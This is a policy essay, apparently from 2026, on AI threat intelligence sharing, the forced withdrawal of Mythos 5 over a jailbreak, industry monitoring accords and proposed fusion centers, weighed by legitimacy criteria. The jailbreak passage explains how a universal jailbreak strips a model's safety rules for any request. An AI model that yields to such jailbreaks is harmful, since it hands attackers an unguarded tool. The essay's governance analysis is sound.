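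In the order, Trump told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including access to advanced models where appropriate. Andersen insisted that the agency was ready, but more than a thousand people had left, including key experts in AI security, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The administration was also proposing to cut the agency's budget by a further $700 million, according to the Brennan Center.

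The order also gave officials until 1 August to design a voluntary scheme for AI companies to show the government their most capable models before release. The government would get up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners received it. The National Security Agency (NSA) would use a classified test to decide which models were capable enough to qualify. Trump ruled out compulsory licences.

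### Eighteen days in June

The government intervened before either arrangement was ready. On 12 June, alarmed by a jailbreak, it forced Anthropic to take down Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the version of the same model with added safeguards. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and not universal, and it restored both models on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. Horizon reported in June that the Commerce Department had restricted foreign access to a particular frontier model using export controls, which usually apply to chips and chip-making equipment.

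Much of the dispute was about whether the jailbreak was universal or narrow, which the two sides could have tested together. A universal jailbreak gets a model to drop its safety rules on nearly any subject, so one person who finds it can give everyone else an unguarded hacking tool. A narrow one might work only for a single kind of request that a search engine could answer anyway. Anthropic could see whether customers were using the jailbreak, and the intelligence agencies might have known whether a hostile state was looking for one. Hersman writes that without a common set of facts, the two sides made up the rules as they went along, in what she calls a "pickup game".

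Meserole thinks the larger surprise was also avoidable. Early in 2025, researchers predicted that the best score on a well-known programming test would reach about 87 percent by early 2026. The leading models scored around 80 percent at the start of the year, and Mythos later scored 93 percent. AI systems had also been finding unknown flaws in real software since 2024. Meserole speaks for companies that benefit when a new model looks like ordinary progress, but the forecast was public a year before the government reacted.

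With shared facts, the parties might have found out what they disagreed about in fewer than 18 days. Those facts would not have settled everything, because two people can agree that a jailbreak would help 50 criminals a month and still disagree about whether that justifies withdrawing a tool that thousands of defenders use.

The episode also gave companies a reason not to report weaknesses, since officials may respond by taking the product off the market. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) argue in *The Next Mythos Moments* that improvising will be harder with later AI risks. Hersman expects biological risks to be among the next. Network defenders have patches and two decades of information-sharing centers, but companies and officials have no established way to exchange information about biological threats.

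### The accord and the task force

Trump's next step relied on the companies to watch themselves. On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the president's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that these controls work, an outside auditor independently assesses whether they do, and a board committee oversees all of it.

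The signatories also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards, but Mascellino mentions no promise to exchange evidence about hostile users. In terms of the earlier example, the accord might raise each company's chance of noticing a trace above 30 percent without changing how often the companies share what they notice. Trump called the accord morally binding. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called it "only a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled, according to Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

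Five days later, Trump announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms, infrastructure operators and civil-society groups. Geller (2026) pointed out in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA, which has spent years building relationships with infrastructure operators, had no visible part in it. A month later, experts told Geller (2026) for *As the White House touts its AI task force* that the task force could stumble without CISA.

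The task force met on 12 November. Emil Michael, its vice chair and the Defense Department's technology chief, reported progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). Members also discussed how to get infrastructure companies to describe attacks without fear of legal consequences. The 2015 information-sharing law already offers some of that protection but was due to expire within a month.

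*CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the agency's yearlong schedule for reviewing its services while it rebuilds after the staff cuts. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants the government to declare AI a critical infrastructure sector with CISA in charge. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, told CyberScoop that choosing a lead agency for AI security would start a turf war (*The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, 2026).

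### More work on cyberattacks, less on influence

Federal activity on AI and computer security grew quickly in 2026. In late November the White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026) promoted another coordinated effort, to modernise federal systems. But the federal teams that tracked covert political campaigns in 2024 had closed or lost most of that work, and the new bodies deal with software flaws, infrastructure and the behaviour of AI models.

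The evidence in the Marsh case shows how uneven the result is:

| Evidence | Nearest channel | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts asking for comments by "Americans" | Frontier Model Forum | The agreement covers attacks on models, and these users were customers |
| 60 fake accounts | Informal contact with other platforms and researchers | The FBI team that exchanged such tips closed in 2025 |
| False password-reset page | An ISAC or CISA's automated exchange | Marsh's campaign or its security firm has to belong |
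| Intercepted message about payment | Secret briefings for Congress | Officials decided against public warnings before the midterms |

Only the password-reset page fits a channel that the government still supports. It would probably arrive there as another attempt to steal an email login, with nothing to connect it to a cloned newspaper or a Senate race. The clearinghouse could not use it, since the attackers fooled an aide and did not exploit a software flaw.

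Work on software flaws has the advantages that helped the CVE list survive, because it doesn't involve anyone's opinions and it serves powerful organisations. But keeping it separate from the monitoring of propaganda helps operators who combine hacking with propaganda, as Iran did in 2024 when it stole material from Trump's campaign.

### Three proposals for joining the evidence

The IT-ISAC, Scott Algeier's organisation for technology companies, opposes creating a new center for AI threats. Its paper *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one tool among many and that nobody has set up an ISAC for phishing. The paper says existing centers already discuss AI threats, and each knows how an attack would affect its own industry. It adds that if officials have intelligence about AI-driven attacks, they can share it now.

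The IT-ISAC would lose business to a rival, but its argument is reasonable for intrusions. A hospital needs to block a malicious server whether a person or a model set it up. Meserole likewise told Congress that strengthening trusted channels would be faster than creating new institutions. But sector centers mostly collect evidence from victims. AI companies add the prompts in which attackers explain their plans, and this evidence does not belong to any one sector and is hard to turn into indicators.

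The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, would combine the government's own information first. Its paper *After Mythos*, by Rosen and Covino, proposes that the White House name the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) the "federal fusion point" for AI risks. ODNI would collect classified intelligence, CAISI would contribute what it learns from companies and outside testers, and ODNI would send warnings to CISA, other agencies and industry at whatever level of secrecy each could receive. The paper also proposes an exchange in which AI and cloud companies detect hacking by AI agents together.

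This plan needs no new agency, and it covers the government's secret evidence, which an ISAC seldom sees. But ODNI gave up its Foreign Malign Influence Center in 2025 and issued no public warnings before the midterms. Gathering evidence in one place won't inform voters if the officials in charge choose not to share it. The Wall Street Journal has reported that Trump picked his intelligence chief to head the AI task force, so the arrangement may come about without anyone adopting the plan.

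Hersman's AI Threat Fusion Center would put company staff and intelligence analysts in the same secure building. Companies would supply suspicious patterns of behaviour, dangerous prompts and answers, and signs of foreign targeting. The government would supply classified intelligence about who is trying to do what. The center would start with biological, chemical and nuclear risks, where companies know little about what a real weapons programme looks like.

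She expects few company employees to hold security clearances, which are open only to US citizens, so the center would rely on a small core of cleared experts and give one-time briefings to some others. Analysts would also write "tear lines", summaries with a lower classification that readers can detach from the full report and pass on. To avoid antitrust trouble, companies would send anonymised data to the center rather than to one another.

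Two of her safeguards conflict with the center's purpose. She would keep identifiable user logs out of it, which protects innocent users but makes it harder to link traces. If an intercepted message contains a phone number, the quickest way to connect the message to a chatbot account is to check which account uses that number. The center could compare scrambled versions of the numbers and reveal only those that match. Ordinary hashes would not hide the numbers, because a computer can hash every possible phone number and see which one matches, so the two sides would need a method based on secret keys.

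Hersman also wants a firewall, so that regulators and police could not use what companies share to punish them. After the June withdrawal, few companies would join without one. But if a company told the center that its newest model gives good advice on spreading a virus, officials would want to stop the release, and the company would say that doing so broke the agreement. An exception for emergencies would let officials act, but it would cover the cases that companies fear most.

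### The Senate's verdict on earlier fusion centers

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US states and cities set up more than 70 fusion centers with money from the Department of Homeland Security. Police officers and federal staff were supposed to combine local reports with national intelligence to catch terrorists whom no single agency could detect. In October 2012 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published the results of a two-year inquiry into the centers.

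Its staff reviewed 610 draft intelligence reports that federal officers at the centers had written over 13 months. The department had cancelled 188 of them, often because they contained nothing useful or might have broken rules that protect Americans' privacy. Most of the reports that went out had nothing to do with terrorism, and the investigators found none that had uncovered a terrorist threat. They also found that the department did not know what it had spent, with estimates ranging from $289 million to $1.4 billion.

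A false alarm in November 2011 is especially relevant to detecting AI-enabled threats. The Illinois center reported that Russian hackers had broken into a water utility and destroyed a pump. The login from Russia was real, but it came from a contractor who had checked the system while on holiday there, and the FBI found no evidence of an attack. The center had wrongly connected the login to the broken pump. A phone call to the contractor would have revealed the mistake, much as a phone call by Lead Stories later exposed James Talarico's false accuser.

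Joseph Lieberman, who chaired the full Senate committee, disagreed with the inquiry's conclusion, and the department said the evidence was out of date. The investigators also concentrated on what the centers did for federal counterterrorism, so they had less to say about whether local police found the centers useful.

Hersman's design avoids some of these problems. She proposes one national center with specialists, whereas the department supported dozens of local centers and sent them staff with as little as a week's training. She also limits the center to a subject with little connection to politics. Missouri's center, by contrast, circulated a report in 2009 that linked supporters of the presidential candidate Ron Paul with militias. If Congress later extended the new center's work to influence operations, the danger of linking political views with threats would return.

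Volume would also be a problem. The department rewarded its officers partly for the number of reports they filed, and AI companies, which process billions of requests, could produce far more. Biological plots are also rarer than terrorist ones, so nearly every virology question that reached the center would come from a student or a scientist. Meserole's advice to favour meaningful signals over volume is sound, but an analyst cannot always tell which reports are meaningful before combining them with others.

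Hersman takes her model from the National Counterterrorism Center, which Congress set up in 2004 to combine intelligence from different agencies. In November 2009 a Nigerian banker warned the US embassy in Abuja that his son had fallen in with extremists in Yemen. Other intelligence showed that al-Qaeda's branch there was preparing an attack and that a Nigerian might be involved. The center had access to both pieces of information, but nobody connected them. On Christmas Day the son, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit with a bomb in his underwear, but the device failed and passengers held him down.

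## Which division of the work would be legitimate?

An organisation is competent if it gets the answer right, and legitimate if other people ought to rely on its answer, or obey a decision based on it, even when they can't check it themselves. The National Counterterrorism Center had a clear legal mandate in 2009, but its analysts missed Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab. Graphika had no mandate when it tied the James Talarico video to Storm-1516 within a day.

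*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) examines bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which make rules without being governments. It defines legitimacy as the right to rule. People who accept that an institution has this right have a reason to follow its rules whether or not they approve of them. A county clerk has a similar reason to block a server when she trusts whoever sent the warning.

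An organization can have the right to do this work without being widely believed to have it. *Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes* (Black, 2008) focuses on belief, because a regulator without a state's powers achieves little unless people accept it. Both matter here, since a federal warning about a Russian video may deserve trust and still fail if half the voters think the agency works for the other party.

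The legitimacy a detector needs depends on what it does to people. A warning requires people's trust, a ban cuts off someone's access to a service, and a referral may bring armed police to someone's door.

### Five criteria

**Lawful authority.** The organisation needs permission from someone entitled to give it. In ordinary privatisation, a government chooses a task, signs a contract and can later decline to renew it. In *Public-Private Cybersecurity* (Texas Law Review, 2017), however, Eichensehr argues that companies chose many of their own tasks in American cybersecurity, so the government has no routine opportunity to take them back.

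**Impartiality.** An organisation should apply its rules the same way no matter who benefits. Buchanan and Keohane cite research showing that in the 1990s the International Monetary Fund enforced its lending conditions less strictly on countries with powerful patrons. A detector would also be partial if it exposed only the operations that embarrassed its clients' rivals or the governing party's opponents.

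**Openness to correction.** Outsiders need enough information to find mistakes. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that keeps withholding it with a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic inspect the car. Detectors have some good reasons for secrecy, so they may have to let a trusted reviewer see what the public cannot.

**Appeal for the accused.** A person who loses an account, or whose name appears in a report, needs somewhere to contest the decision.

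Citizens expect a government to protect them whether or not they can pay. Eichensehr suggests that private companies providing a public good should meet a similar standard of fairness.

No arrangement will meet all five criteria perfectly. Buchanan and Keohane treat their tests as cumulative, and would accept a flawed institution if the alternatives were worse and it could correct its faults. In a later lecture, Keohane adapted the standard to places without strong government, which is closer to the situation of a county election office that has lost federal support.

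### Four arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Lawful authority | Impartiality | Openness to correction | Appeal | Service to those who cannot pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies police themselves | Users' agreement to the rules | Doubtful when the company has a stake | Public cases, private logs | The company's own form | Some free warnings |
| The market supplies intelligence | Clients' consent | Rivals check one another, but clients set priorities | Good for public reports | Almost none | Poor |
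| The state leads | Strong if a law sets limits | Doubtful near elections | Limited by secrecy | Courts, once there is a charge | Good while funding lasts |
| Duties are split around a neutral body | Needs a law or formal agreement | Good if no party controls appointments | Good | Good | Good if the public pays |

Self-policing is better for privacy because the AI company already holds the conversations and no other organisation has to read them. The company can also act within minutes. Users agreed to its rules, but a translator who depends on one of a few leading models had limited choice. Buchanan and Keohane observe similarly that a weak country hardly joins the World Trade Organization voluntarily, because staying out would hurt it too much. The company also investigates and judges the same case, and sometimes has a stake in it, as OpenAI did when it exposed a campaign against American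 data centers.

Outsiders can partly make up for this. Buchanan and Keohane argue that when many outside groups each know something about an institution, its staff can't predict when someone will put the pieces together, so they have a reason to behave well. That works for a fake news site, which anyone can inspect, but works badly for a user banned by mistake, because the evidence is in the company's logs. Self-policing is therefore defensible for closing accounts if an outside reviewer can examine a sample of the decisions.

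Competing firms have reasons to look for one another's mistakes. After CrowdStrike blamed Russia for the 2016 break-in at the Democratic National Committee, other firms reviewed the evidence and agreed. Rivals can make mistakes too. Norse, a cyber intelligence firm, blamed a disgruntled employee for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, and the FBI, which had blamed North Korea, publicly rejected the theory.

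Black (2009), in *Legitimacy and the competition for regulatory share*, notes that regulators without a legal mandate have to persuade people to follow them and may compete for their support. Intelligence firms likewise need their customers' trust, but a campaign that can't afford to hire a firm has no influence over any of these firms. Buchanan and Keohane point out that the World Bank has long been highly accountable, but mainly to its largest donors.

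Public money could buy protection for such campaigns and for small counties. It would also create a contract with the firm. Contracts are the usual way to hold private firms to public standards, but Eichensehr finds them missing in cybersecurity. A state could require the firm to publish its methods and hear complaints. The contract would also let officials end the service, as CISA did with the election ISAC.

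The state has the best claim to authority over everyone. It can be authorised by an elected legislature, it can protect towns that would never attract a commercial firm, and it must prove criminal charges in court. But officials have an interest in what election monitoring finds, and they may want more data than the task requires. Eichensehr retells a journalist's account of a 2011 meeting at which bankers were incredulous when Keith Alexander, then director of the National Security Agency, suggested that they let the agency install surveillance equipment on their networks.

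Legal limits address some of this. France restricts Viginum to public material and foreign deception, which has won the agency support across party lines. But a later government can loosen such limits, and it can also abandon the work, as happened in 2025 when federal teams closed even though they had lawful authority.

The fourth arrangement leaves detection to companies and researchers and gives the state the work that requires secret intelligence or force. A neutral body connects evidence, reviews disputed findings and hears complaints. In 2016 Microsoft proposed an international organisation that would do part of this, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society would review evidence that a state had carried out a cyberattack.

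A neutral body has to satisfy people who want incompatible things. Black describes how ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, kept changing its membership and procedures in response to critics and ended up with little legitimacy with anyone. Dividing the work also makes it easier to avoid blame, because an analyst can say that the platform made the decision and the platform can say that it relied on the analyst.

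Giving the body a narrow task would help, and American judges already perform one. To shut down a botnet, a network of computers that criminals have hijacked, Microsoft takes its evidence to a federal judge, who first hears the case in secret so that the criminals cannot move their operation. In two cases the judges made Microsoft post bonds of $250,000 and $300,000. After the shutdown the court publishes the filings, and several months pass before a final judgment, so a business affected by mistake has time to object. Eichensehr considers this the best of her four examples of public-private cybersecurity. No accused operator had come forward by 2017, so she suggests that judges appoint a lawyer to argue the operator's side.

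The same procedure could work for a suspected spy whom investigators cannot warn in advance. To deal with blame-shifting, each organisation could answer for its own mistakes, and the neutral body could accept every complaint and work out who was responsible.

### Does a private successor inherit the accusation of censorship?

If a university group started reporting false voting claims to platforms because CISA had stopped, the critics who accused the Election Integrity Partnership of censoring for the government would probably accuse the new group too.

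The group would be harder to accuse of acting for the government if officials had closed their own programme and denounced the work. A university also has no power to punish a platform that refuses to cooperate. But Eichensehr notes that officials sometimes welcome private accusations against foreign states because they can then deny responsibility. The group should therefore disclose any government money, requests or tips it receives.

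If analysts flag mostly one party's supporters, a complaint about bias is just as strong whether they work for a government agency or a private group. A complaint about unfair treatment could be stronger against a private group, because constitutional guarantees of due process and freedom-of-information laws generally don't bind private organisations.

Whether the group's work is legitimate depends largely on what it does with its findings. Black observes that people may accept an organisation as a lobbyist but reject it as a regulator. Little of the accusation carries over to a group that publishes evidence under its own name, as newspapers and researchers have always done, but much more does to a group with a private channel to a platform's enforcement team, because that group has power over other people's posts.

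A private firm also has no automatic duty to step in. Buchanan and Keohane use the term "duty dumping" for assigning a duty to an institution merely because it has the resources and nobody else is acting. Graphika's success with the Talarico video doesn't oblige it to watch every county race. A government's decision to withdraw for political reasons also doesn't prove that the work was illegitimate, since officials can be wrong about that.

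### When the government may misuse the data

The same records can identify a foreign spy or a critic of the government. The Department of Homeland Security subpoenaed the names behind Instagram accounts that tracked immigration raids, which showed how officials might use such records.

Dividing records among organisations makes some abuses harder and others easier. Suppose four organisations each hold different records about a protester, and each independently gives in to an improper demand half the time. An official who needs all four sets to build a full picture of her life succeeds about 6 percent of the time (0.5⁴). If any one set is enough, perhaps because a chat log alone reveals her plans, the official can try each organisation in turn and succeeds about 94 percent of the time.

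The protection also depends on the organisations deciding independently. If the government could pressure all four at once, so that they either all gave in or all refused, the official would get the full picture half the time. The government can put this kind of pressure on AI companies, and in June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Many technology companies resisted surveillance after Edward Snowden's disclosures, when defending privacy was good for business, but their interests can change, which is why Eichensehr calls the private sector "a fickle guardian of public values".

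Fragmentation also protects foreign operators, since monitors that rarely share evidence identify few culprits. Researchers and agencies should freely share public evidence about fake websites, cloned newspapers and malicious servers, but treat private information differently. When several independent groups examine the public evidence, it is also harder for a government to invent a foreign plot or hide a real one.

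Private conversations and login records should stay with the organisations that already hold them. An investigator would send a specific question, such as whether a certain phone number belongs to an account, and a court or neutral reviewer would approve and record it. Deleting old records would also prevent officials from seizing them, but it would leave less evidence for legitimate investigations. These rules would slow investigators down, which is acceptable for an influence campaign that runs for months but could be fatal when someone is about to attack a school.

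### Five steps, three kinds of threat

An organisation can be legitimate in one role but not in another. Black cites the argument that ICANN may coordinate technical matters but should not make broader policy, because it decides behind closed doors with limited participation. Detection work can be divided similarly.

| Step | Cyber intrusion | Influence operation | Planned violence |
|---|---|---|---|
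| Notice | Security firms and AI companies | AI companies, platforms and researchers | AI company |
| Investigate | The same firms, with an ISAC combining reports | Researchers, using platform data | Company reviewers, then police |
| Attribute | Firms name groups and states; prosecutors name individuals | Officials independent of ministers name states; researchers do so if officials stay silent | Police identify the user |
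| Warn | ISACs and CISA | Investigators warn the target; officials or researchers warn voters | Police |
| Act | Network owners; courts for other people's computers | Platforms, against fake accounts | Police, with a judge's review |

**Cyber intrusion** is the easiest case because indicators describe machines and rarely reveal anyone's opinions. Large companies need little help detecting intrusions. Eichensehr repeats an account in which the FBI showed banks a list of cases it was tracking, and the banks already knew about all but one. Public money should therefore go to counties, clinics and campaigns that have no security firm. Whoever confirms a break-in should also tell the victim directly, since an ISAC's alert may never reach a non-member.

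Private firms can legitimately attribute an intrusion to a state if they publish enough evidence for rivals to test the claim, but they should leave the naming of individuals to prosecutors. In 2015 a private report on a Chinese military hacking unit revealed an officer's home address, his licence plate and partly obscured photographs of his child. The officer had no clear way to object, whereas a man whom the security firm Mandiant had named first at least gained the right to answer the charges in court when US prosecutors indicted him.

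Firms can also act on computers they already protect. In 2014 a coalition including Cisco and Microsoft removed more than 43,000 installations of a Chinese espionage group's malicious software from such computers without involving the police. Firms should need a court's approval to interfere with anyone else's computers or seize web addresses, as they do in botnet takedowns.

**Influence operations** need a stricter limit on the state, because its investigators would be reading political speech. A government agency should look only for foreign deception, and only in public material. Where no trusted agency exists, companies and researchers have to do this work, so platforms need to restore researchers' access to data. If the operators are Americans breaking no law, as may be true of the fake local news sites that VisionHeight found, researchers can publish the evidence, but the government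 should not get involved.

Blaming a foreign state during a campaign can affect votes. Officials with access to secret intelligence are best placed to make the accusation, provided ministers cannot tell them when to speak, as is true of Canada's panel of civil servants. When officials stay silent, researchers can name the state themselves if they publish their evidence and let other experts challenge it. The target should hear first, which in the invented case means Ellen Marsh's aide, who can expose the forged email.

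Platforms should then remove the fake accounts under published rules, and the government should not ask them to take down Americans' posts. Platforms should also let users appeal to someone outside the company. Otherwise, real voters mistaken for part of a network could lose their accounts just before an election.

**Planned violence** is different because a single conversation may contain all the evidence, and there may be no time to look for more. Often only the AI company can see that conversation, so its trained reviewers should decide whether a threat is credible and hand credible cases to the police. The police have the legal power to identify the user, search a home and protect the intended victim. The company can end the chat or close the account, but it should never confront the user itself.

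A neutral body cannot approve each of a company's referrals to police beforehand when someone may die within hours. It could review the decision afterwards, as long as the company sends police the whole conversation, including the chatbot's replies, and someone eventually tells the user about the referral. The company should not refer users to police who would use the referral against dissidents.

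The reviewers should examine a random sample of referrals and of cases that companies dismissed. Reviewing only one kind of mistake would push companies towards making the other.
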